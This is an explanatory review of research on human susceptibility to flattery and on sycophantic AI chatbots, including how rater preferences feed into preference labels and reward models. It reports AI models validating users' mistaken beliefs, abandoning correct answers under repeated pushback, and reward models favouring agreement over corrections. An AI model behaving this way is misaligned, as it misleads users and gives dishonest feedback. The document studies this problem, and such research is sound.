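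The researchers then asked whether people want praise for everything or only for what they think they do well. Women in one experiment answered questions for a computer that was supposedly analysing their personalities, then chose what they wanted it to tell them. For each attribute, they picked two of six questions, three inviting praise and three inviting criticism. The main analysis covered 20 women who had rated themselves clearly well on one attribute and clearly badly on another. Of the questions they picked, 65% invited praise for their best attribute, compared with 38% for their worst.

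The women were still much keener to hear about their best attribute than their worst. Half ranked their best attribute first among the five, and only 5% ranked it last. But when the subject was a weakness, they tended to ask for criticism, and overall self-esteem made no detectable difference. A second study, of college roommates, produced the same pattern. In a third, 62% of 26 participants preferred to spend time with someone who had criticised their worst attribute rather than someone who had praised it, but this could be due to chance. Samples this small could also easily miss a modest effect of overall self-esteem. In the third study, people with low self-esteem favoured the critic more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

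These results seem to conflict with Edward Jones's view that flattery works best on qualities the target has doubts about. Certainty may explain the difference, since Swann, Pelham and Krull report that people try to confirm a self-view mainly when they are sure of it. They also report that only people who rated themselves quite badly preferred criticism. A user may therefore enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant when unsure about it, but distrust the same reply when certain the plan is bad.

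The same rater might therefore reward praise for their writing and dislike praise for their mathematics. How broadly a rater interprets a compliment may also matter. Ashokkumar and Swann report that people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone when they took it to be about one concrete thing they had done, but had trouble with it when they connected it to what sort of person they were. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that AI models mostly praise the user's answer or argument and less often their intelligence. Self-esteem may therefore affect how people receive this kind of praise less than the experiments on social confidence suggest.

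### Thinking style, gender and experience with computers

Other research used computers as the flatterers. In a trivia game described in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), flattery improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the computer communicated through text and a cartoon character rather than synthetic speech. Because this gender difference depended on the format, it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to predict how raters will behave.

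Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions, so a flattering computer could be better liked but have less influence.

In the first of two experiments in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010), flattery from a computer made people who rely less on analytical thinking less likely to accept its suggestions, although one might expect them to be easier to win over. Flattery had no such effect on more analytical people, who may have judged each suggestion on its merits.

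In the second experiment, participants again found the flattering computer more socially attractive, but they were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do another task while using the computer. Similarly, in the 1990 experiments, people with negative self-views stopped resisting praise when they had to remember a phone number. In both cases, doubting the praise seems to have taken effort, so raters who are tired or distracted may reward flattery more, whatever their personalities.

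Thinking style did not consistently predict reactions to flattery. *The more humanlike, the better?*, from the same year, describes an experiment that varied a computer's voice and its flattery. Less analytical and more intuitive participants rated a computer with a recorded human voice more highly and followed its suggestions more often, but the experiment's summary mentions no similar difference in responses to flattery. A rater who is easily charmed by a humanlike manner may therefore not be especially susceptible to compliments.

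Liking and compliance can move in opposite directions, so it matters what raters are asked. They may favour a flattering response when asked which one they prefer, because it made them feel good, but hold the flattery against it when asked which is more accurate. Lee's participants did not compare responses, so the experiments do not show which reaction would have more influence on a single label that covers both preference and accuracy.

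Experience with computers may also affect how people respond to flattery. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, give more detail on the earlier finding that only experienced users reacted to a flattering computer as people do to a flattering person. Those users tended to believe the computer was telling the truth, felt better after the flattery and thought the computer had performed better.

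In their own experiment on teamwork, with 60 students, Johnson and Gardner found that experienced users who had the computer as a teammate rated its information lower and followed its suggestions less than those who worked alone or in a team of people. They suggest that experienced users treated the computer as a member of the group and then found it disappointing. Reacting socially to a computer can therefore lead people to judge it more harshly, as well as making them easier to flatter. These users' experience was with the computers of the early 2000s, and almost anyone who rates chatbots today would probably have counted as experienced.

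### Need for approval, influence and status

A need for approval seems likely to make people more susceptible to flattery. *Self-esteem and the need for social approval* (1972) examined how this need varies with self-esteem. Participants evaluated a fictitious person, either anonymously or in the belief that this person would read the evaluation and then meet them. The results supported the hypothesis that people with high and low self-esteem both need approval more than those in the middle. The experiment measured how people behaved when they could gain approval, not how they reacted to praise.

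Rhodes and Wood combined studies of persuasion and conformity in 1992 and found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with high or low self-esteem. One explanation is that a person has to take in a message and then yield to it. People with low self-esteem may be less likely to take it in, while those with high self-esteem may be less likely to yield.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a peak in the middle. Suppose the chances of taking in a message are 30%, 60% and 90% for people with low, moderate and high self-esteem, and the chances of yielding to it are 90%, 60% and 30%. Multiplying the two gives the chance of being influenced:

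- low self-esteem: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- moderate self-esteem: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- high self-esteem: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Someone who looked only for a straight-line relationship between self-esteem and influence would find nothing in these numbers.

A compliment is much easier to understand than an argument, so the first stage of persuasion, taking in the message, may hardly matter for flattery. Users also do not have to change their minds when a chatbot agrees with them. Being easy to persuade is therefore different from being easy to flatter, and a general measure of gullibility may not identify the raters who reward sycophancy.

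Swann, Pelham and Krull argue that narcissism cannot explain their results, because the people who sought praise for their strengths also sought criticism of their weaknesses. They based this on participants' choices, not on a measure of narcissism, so highly narcissistic people might still want praise for everything.

Status and culture are harder to treat as personal traits. Gordon found that flattery's advantage over other tactics was largest when the target was a superior, but the same person can be a superior at work and a beginner in an evening class. Kwang and Swann note that several reviews take the wish for praise to be common across cultures. They object that many of the underlying studies did not measure self-views, and most people in most societies have positive ones. A liking for praise in many countries could therefore come from a wish to be seen favorably or a wish to have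 one's self-view confirmed.

### Whether susceptibility is a stable trait

Most of the experiments measured each person's reaction only once, so they cannot distinguish a stable susceptibility to flattery from the effects of mood, the wording of the praise or chance.

Chance alone can make identical raters look very different. If every rater in a large group has exactly a 60% chance of choosing the flattering response, and each makes ten comparisons, about one in six will choose it four times or fewer and about one in six will choose it eight times or more. The difference between these two sets of raters would disappear if they did the task again, so an analyst would be wrong to call the first set resistant and the second susceptible.

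The findings on self-esteem are stronger evidence than a spread of this kind. Swann, Griffin and colleagues measured students' social confidence at the start of the semester, before the experiment, and it predicted which evaluation they would believe. Chance would not reliably produce that result across dozens of studies. Self-views also appear stable, since when students in the 1989 research rated their five attributes again after four months, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77. If self-view is stable and affects reactions to praise, those reactions should be partly stable too.

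That part may be small, however, because a stable self-view does not make every reaction that depends on it equally stable, and the interactions in the meta-analysis were modest. The preference for praise also changed with the situation, for example between dating and marriage. In *When flattery gets you nowhere*, Gagne, Khan and colleagues (2008) studied another motive for rejecting praise, the wish to protect an existing relationship. Daters with high self-esteem were less inclined to discount positive feedback, and instead protected their relationships by judging the alternative partner less attractive.

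The evidence supports a limited tendency for people to believe praise that matches how they see themselves, especially when they have time to think about it. It does not establish that some people are easy to flatter on every subject. A single susceptibility score for each rater could therefore be misleading. A rater who rewards praise for their writing and penalises it for their mathematics would average close to zero and look indifferent to flattery.

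## How people react to sycophantic AI, and how much they differ

Since 2025, several experiments have tested how people react to sycophantic chatbots. On average, people rate a chatbot that sides with them somewhat higher than one that criticises them. In one experiment, just over half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot from three versions. Researchers know much less about how people differ, mainly because most participants used only one version.

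### Ratings of advice about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either backed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

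Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 for the live chats, increases of roughly 9 to 15%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it.

Sycophancy had a modest effect on ratings in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. It raised them by about a third of a standard deviation, based on the confidence interval, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. This is close to the 0.31 that Gordon found for flattery between people. Sycophancy had a larger effect on how participants saw themselves, making them feel more in the right by about a full point.

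Cheng and colleagues also tested whether any trait moderated these effects, making the difference between sycophantic and critical replies larger or smaller. None did for ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return. Gender, AI use and agreeableness did predict the ratings themselves. For example, an agreeable participant might rate sycophantic and critical replies alike half a point higher than a disagreeable one would, which would make them a more generous rater but no more susceptible to flattery.

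Two moderators did change how much sycophancy affected participants' judgment of the conflict. In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, sycophancy convinced people with positive attitudes to AI more strongly that they were right. In the other, it had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But participants formed that impression from the reply, so it is not a trait, and agreeing with the reply may have made the adviser seem objective.

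The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covered only two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants. Quality ratings were 9% higher in both, and the researchers concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, which became "almost anyone" in the published article. They argued in the preprint that the average effect barely changed after they accounted for traits and their interactions. But an average can stay the same even if the effect varies a lot from person to person.

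### A choice between three chatbots

In the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 participants to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported their views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. Participants used the versions in random order, without labels, then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to.

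Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 split 125 to 102 between the two alternatives, but it doesn't show which alternative got more. Neither the topic of conversation nor the order of the versions made a significant difference.

A 54.6% share is a bigger lead among three options than between two. If the people who chose the least popular version had split between the other two in the same proportions as everyone else, the sycophantic version would have received about 69% of the votes.

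Participants' reasons varied with their choice. Those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to, and less likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

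Participants' reasons suggest that some people value feeling understood and others value an independent opinion. But participants gave these reasons after choosing, and may have named whatever was most noticeable about the version they picked. The nearly even split is also weak evidence of lasting differences. If every participant had the same 54.6% chance of choosing the sycophantic version, the split would look the same. To find out whether the other 227 people are consistently less susceptible, researchers would have to ask all 500 to choose again, preferably on another day and about another problem.

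### Enjoying agreement or disliking disagreement

Raters could prefer a sycophantic response because they enjoy affirmation, because they dislike disagreement, or both. With a neutral response for comparison, the difference in ratings has two parts:

sycophantic − critical = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

The first part is the reward for affirmation and the second is the penalty for disagreement. Cheng and colleagues could measure only the two combined, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The researchers had instructed the model to stay polite in its critical replies, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

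Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral version by taking an ordinary response and using a second model call to remove any validating language. In an earlier study with 391 participants, people rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not for practical information (d = 0.07). In a three-week study, participants also found conversations with the sycophantic version more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. People therefore seem to like affirmation in itself, and not to tire of it quickly. The second call may also have made the neutral version sound a little flat, which would exaggerate the effect.

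People's first choices among the three versions don't show how much they dislike disagreement. The neutral and challenging versions were about equally popular, but people who dislike being challenged would mostly have chosen the sycophantic version, leaving few to pick the neutral one. If all 273 people who chose the sycophantic version preferred the neutral version to the challenging one, the neutral version would have won easily between those two. Their second choices would show how much they disliked disagreement.

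*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm users before gently raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to contradict users. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one persona. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard.

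The middle columns of the table come from automated benchmarks. The last two show how much higher participants rated each persona than the objective one, on five-point scales.

| Persona | Responses validating the user | Answers correct after repeated pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
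| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the objective persona as clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline did not improve its ratings, even for the hard-sycophantic persona, which abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure on the benchmark.

With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. Ratings were also high. The hard-sycophantic persona averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect, which left little room for a higher score.

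A much larger experiment found something similar. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an ordinary model or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely.

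Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. They compared their ordinary model with 102 others from 17 companies and found it about average in sycophancy. The participants' tasks were less personal than a quarrel with a friend, where people may want more support.

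Opposite reactions could cancel out in the average. If half the participants had rated the sycophantic personas 0.3 points higher than the baseline and the other half had rated them 0.3 points lower, Naveed and Fain would have found no average difference. Each person could have a different ideal amount of validation, with the average ideal close to what current models offer and individual ideals well above or below it.

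The reason the objective persona did badly is less clear. Naveed and Fain had told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, so it differed from the baseline in agreement, praise and length. They could not tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the persona did it. This matters for training because a reward model could learn to favour a warm way of disagreeing if manner is the problem, but a gentler tone would not help much if people dislike the disagreement itself.

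In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones across three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the last experiment, which had 1,183 participants and tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supported or opposed participants' views with facts, while others just validated or disagreed. Validation explained how much participants enjoyed the conversation, and one-sided facts explained most of the change in their political attitudes.

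Participants also saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people often called a sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. So asking raters to reward objectivity may not remove their preference for agreement.

These results suggest that people reward affirmation and penalize disagreement. The reward seems to level off at around the amount of affirmation that ordinary assistants provide, so the strongest pressure in training may be against making a model more candid.

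### Praise combined with agreement

Most of these experiments changed praise and agreement together. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied them separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the model seemed on a seven-point scale.

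| Tone | Presented both sides | Adopted the participant's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the neutral model seem more authentic but the complimentary model less authentic. How authentic the model seemed affected how much participants trusted it. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but start to suspect a motive when several come together. Earlier experiments on flattering computers also found that people can like a flatterer and still be suspicious of it.

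Participants felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the model agreed with them, even though the alternative was only a balanced discussion. This supports the idea that people penalize disagreement. A complimentary tone did not significantly reduce irritation, but it gave participants a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with greater trust. Praise therefore influenced trust both positively and negatively, which may be why its overall effect depends so much on the situation.

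The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary model 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The result for authenticity was only moderately strong (p = 0.033) and concerned one topic in which few people have much stake.

Participants' comments show how differently people can react to the same treatment. Among those whose model both praised and agreed with them, 26 said it seemed too agreeable or insincere, which is nearly half the group if the four groups were about equal in size. A 24-year-old man compared the model to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, while a 69-year-old man in the same group found it "very warm and personable". Another participant, whose model agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because his arguments were good. Participants volunteered these remarks in response to a general question,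 and each had a different conversation, so the comments cannot show how common each reaction is or whether it would recur.

Many of these participants were sceptical of praise directed at them, a reaction that earlier research found mainly in observers. Being the target of flattery therefore does not reliably prevent suspicion, at least when a chatbot praises and agrees at every turn.

### Why finding no moderators does not show that people react alike

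Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for moderators and found none. In the three-week study, the effects on their main outcomes did not depend on agreeableness, the strength of participants' social networks or their earlier trust in AI advice. In the study of emotional and practical support, ratings did not depend on how often people used AI. There are three reasons not to conclude from these results and those of Cheng and colleagues that everyone is about equally susceptible.

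Testing whether people differ in how they react to sycophancy requires a larger sample than measuring the average reaction. To test whether agreeableness matters, for example, researchers can compare the effect of sycophancy in the more agreeable half of the sample with its effect in the less agreeable half. Each effect is estimated from half as many people, which makes it about 1.4 times as uncertain as the overall effect. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the uncertainty by about 1.4 again. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is therefore about twice as large for this difference, called the interaction, as for the average effect.

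In the live chats, the average effect was 0.46 points with a standard error of about 0.10, so the standard error for comparing two halves of the participants would be about 0.20. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is 0.56 points, which would mean sycophancy raised ratings by 0.74 points in one half and 0.18 in the other. If the true effects were 0.60 and 0.32, the experiment would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 3,200 participants instead of 800, and correcting for tests of many traits, as Cheng and colleagues did, would require still more.

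Sun and Wang calculated that their experiment would need 128 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between tone and agreement. The interaction they found was much smaller, and reliably detecting one of that size would take about 380 people. They had 224, so they were somewhat lucky to find it.

The null results are still evidence against large differences. If nearly all of the effect in the live chats had come from agreeable people, Cheng and colleagues would probably have detected it. No trait they tested neatly separates people who are easy to flatter from people who are immune.

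These studies may also have tested the wrong traits. Du and colleagues suggest that self-esteem and gender could affect how people respond to AI flattery, but gender moderated none of the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Research on praise gives more support for self-esteem, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the moderators they discuss. Even self-esteem may be too general, because people can welcome praise for one quality and reject it for another. It might be more useful to ask people who are about to discuss a quarrel how sure they are that they behaved badly.

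The design of the live chats probably reduced differences of this kind. Cheng and colleagues asked for fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was right, partly so that participants' opinions could change. This would have left out many people who were certain they had done wrong. According to self-verification theory, those are the people who would distrust a chatbot that takes their side.

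The third problem is that a single exposure cannot show how sycophancy affects an individual. A participant who rates a sycophantic chatbot 6 out of 7 might have rated a critical one 4, or also 6. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing groups, but they would need both ratings from the same person to see how susceptible that person is.

Differences in susceptibility would barely change the spread of the ratings, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a population in which everyone is mildly susceptible from one in which half the people are not susceptible at all. If sycophancy raised everyone's rating by 0.46 points, the standard deviation would be about 1.41 in both the sycophantic group and the other group. If it raised half the participants' ratings by 0.92 points and had no effect on the rest, the average increase would be the same. The standard deviation in the sycophantic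 group would grow only to about 1.48, assuming susceptibility is unrelated to how generously people rate in general. With 400 people in each group, sampling error alone would often produce a difference that large.

Collecting more ratings per person helps only if each person uses different versions of the chatbot. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study had up to 12 conversations, but always with the same version. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed all three topics with one persona. These ratings can show whether someone consistently rates generously, but not whether they prefer sycophancy. In the choice between three chatbots, each person used every version, but only once.

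Conlon and Schwardmann's design comes closer, because participants could chat with both the ordinary and the more sycophantic model over their ten tasks. Even so, seeing each version about three times, on different tasks, would give only a rough estimate of one person's preference. On average, chatting with AI moved participants' decisions away from their initial leanings, and this effect was larger for people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann think regular users may have learned to allow for a chatbot's bias in their favour. But this finding is about decisions, and regular users may enjoy sycophancy as much as anyone.

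An experiment in progress at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should provide more direct evidence. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are testing people's responses to different levels of sycophancy. They separately vary how far the model shifts a factual answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters or reassures the user. They also ask how confident participants are at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognise, which are both more specific than a general personality trait.

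The MIT researchers hope to find the right level for each user, such as more encouragement for an unsure new employee and less for an experienced manager. That would require each person's preferences to be fairly stable from one topic to the next.

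## How a reaction to flattery becomes a preference label

The experiments on chatbots asked people how much they liked and trusted a reply and whether they would use the chatbot again. Developers usually record much less, often only which of two replies a rater picked.

A rater comparing the two replies about the coffee van may feel pleased to read that the plan is inspired if it is their own, or suspicious if it is someone else's. They may or may not check the sales target and correct for that reaction. They then answer the question on the form, which may ask which reply is more helpful, more honest or simply better.

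Finally, the developer decides which comparisons to keep. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's raters marked how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. If two replies differ only in flattery, the choice of a rater barely swayed by praise may therefore be dropped, while a moderately susceptible rater's choice counts as much as a highly susceptible rater's.

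### Three labelling settings

A developer can pay someone to judge a conversation between a stranger and a model. As an observer, the rater is usually warier of flattery than its target would be, and the rater's self-esteem should have little effect on the judgment. The rater may still pick the sycophantic reply because it seems kinder, or because they don't know enough to spot the stranger's mistake.

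In author-coupled labelling, raters write the prompts and judge the replies themselves, so a model that praises the prompt is praising the rater. How much the praise matters to them depends on the prompt. It matters less to a paid worker who made up a coffee van business just to have something to type, because that worker has no savings at risk and little pride to protect.

Users who click thumbs-up in their own chats bring real problems, and any flattery in the replies is directed at them. They get no instructions, usually react to a single reply, and choose whether to react at all.

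| | Paid rater, stranger's conversation | Rater, own prompt | User clicking thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Observer | Target, perhaps with an invented problem | Target |
| Instructions | Usually | Usually | None |
| Typical label | Choice between replies | Choice or rating | Approval or disapproval of one reply |
| Who decides whether to label | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | The user |

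In the last row, susceptibility can also affect how much of the feedback each user supplies. Suppose one user in ten loves praise and clicks thumbs-up on half of all flattering replies, while the other nine each click on one in a hundred. That one user then supplies about 85% of the thumbs-up that flattering replies receive. A paid rater who has to answer every question cannot gain influence by responding more often.

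### Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and humor. Each feature got a value of +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were about equal. Two features measured how well a reply agreed with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", stated or implied.

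Sharma and colleagues then used the features to predict which reply the rater had chosen:

log-odds of preferring A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Here φ is the value of a feature and α is its weight, the change in log-odds when A has more of that feature and the replies are equal on all the others. On held-out comparisons, the formula predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so these few features captured most of what the large model had learned.

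No feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A reply with a six-point advantage would win 56 times in 100 instead of 50, a difference of 0.24 in log-odds. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

The preference was slight, and some of it may not have been sycophantic. The wording of the two features covers preferences as well as beliefs, so GPT-4 could have counted a reply as agreeing with the user because it was short, as the user had asked. None of the features measured praise, and the closest were friendliness and empathy, so the result is about agreement and is weak evidence about flattery.

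In Bai and colleagues' dataset, the crowdworkers who wrote the prompts also rated the replies. They could chat with a model about any task or topic, saw two replies at each turn, and continued with the one they found more helpful and honest. A reply that matched "the user's views" therefore matched the rater's own views, or at least the views the rater had typed.

Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

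At an early stage, roughly 20 workers provided about 80% of the data. Anthropic decided which of them to keep working with based on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by how they judged replies. With so few people, individual tastes could have affected the data considerably. Sharma and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the comparisons, so their result could mean that nearly every worker slightly preferred agreement or that a few strongly preferred it.

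Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with raters who had not written the prompts. They presented 266 common misconceptions as users' beliefs. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters had no belief of their own at stake, so ignorance explains their mistakes more easily than susceptibility to flattery does. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

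How a reply corrects the user may also matter. The reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on the helpfulness comparisons, scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but only slightly more than half the time for the hardest misconceptions.

### Later datasets

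Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Each margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

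| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, this preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as one would hope, but in Chatbot Arena it was weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even harmless agreement could cause problems later, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general.

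Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF workers as judging replies "as if they had written the requests", but Bai and colleagues report that the workers had written them. Chatbot Arena's voters also judge replies to their own prompts, so authorship alone cannot explain why the two datasets differ so much on invalid moral claims. The voters may have cared more about the answers, and nobody had told them to reward honesty. A further hint is that, as the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The comparison is rough, though, because the datasets also cover different topics, and Chatbot Arena's replies usually come from two different models, one of which may be both more agreeable and better.

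To find out whether some raters reward agreement more than others, researchers need to know who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides this information for 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who first filled in a detailed survey about themselves. As *PRISM-X* (2026) describes, they then wrote their own opening prompts and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest and rated two more replies at each turn.

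Two analyses of PRISM suggest that its participants rewarded warmth. *ELEPHANT* compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 of them from PRISM. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred replies had a more positive tone in both PRISM and UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI judge. The difference was larger in PRISM, where people rated their own conversations.

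Both analyses pooled the raters. Estimating each person's susceptibility from PRISM would be difficult, because participants held about five conversations each and gave fewer than 50 ratings on average. Only the ratings that compare a more flattering reply with a less flattering one would be useful for this estimate.

The fact that labels favor agreement also does not prove that they made models sycophantic, though most of the specialists Ye and colleagues surveyed think they did. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points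 on average. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that before post-training, models rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version they tested did so. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the evidence that preference labels cause sycophancy, but human raters may still contribute to it, because developers often take the example replies from existing models, which may have learned to please raters during their own training. Developers of open models also often have an AI judge make the comparisons, and those labels are weak evidence of how much people like flattery.

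### Supportive tone or shared belief

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose agreement over a correct answer. The rater may like a supportive tone, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the reply that matches it. They call the second case self-agreement. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling, in which the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies, produces more sycophantic rewards and models than independent labelling, because a rater who has written down a mistaken belief is certain to hold it.

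Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If one person in five holds the misconception, then independent raters choose the agreeing reply 40% of the time:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Authors who hold the misconception choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels scores that reply 1.39 higher in log-odds than the alternative, while one trained on independent raters' labels scores it 0.41 lower. If four people in five hold the misconception, independent raters choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time, so changing the raters makes much less difference.

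Independent labelling should therefore help most with beliefs that few people share, such as a user's faith in their own business plan or in their side of a quarrel. It would help less with popular myths, and it might not help at all with tone, since a stranger can also find the warmer reply nicer.

The two explanations also involve different kinds of susceptibility. Self-agreement does not require a liking for praise, so a rater who is indifferent to compliments but sure of their facts would still mark down a correction and look susceptible in the data. Having that rater judge responses to other people's prompts would remove much of the problem, but a rater who enjoys warmth would probably keep rewarding it.

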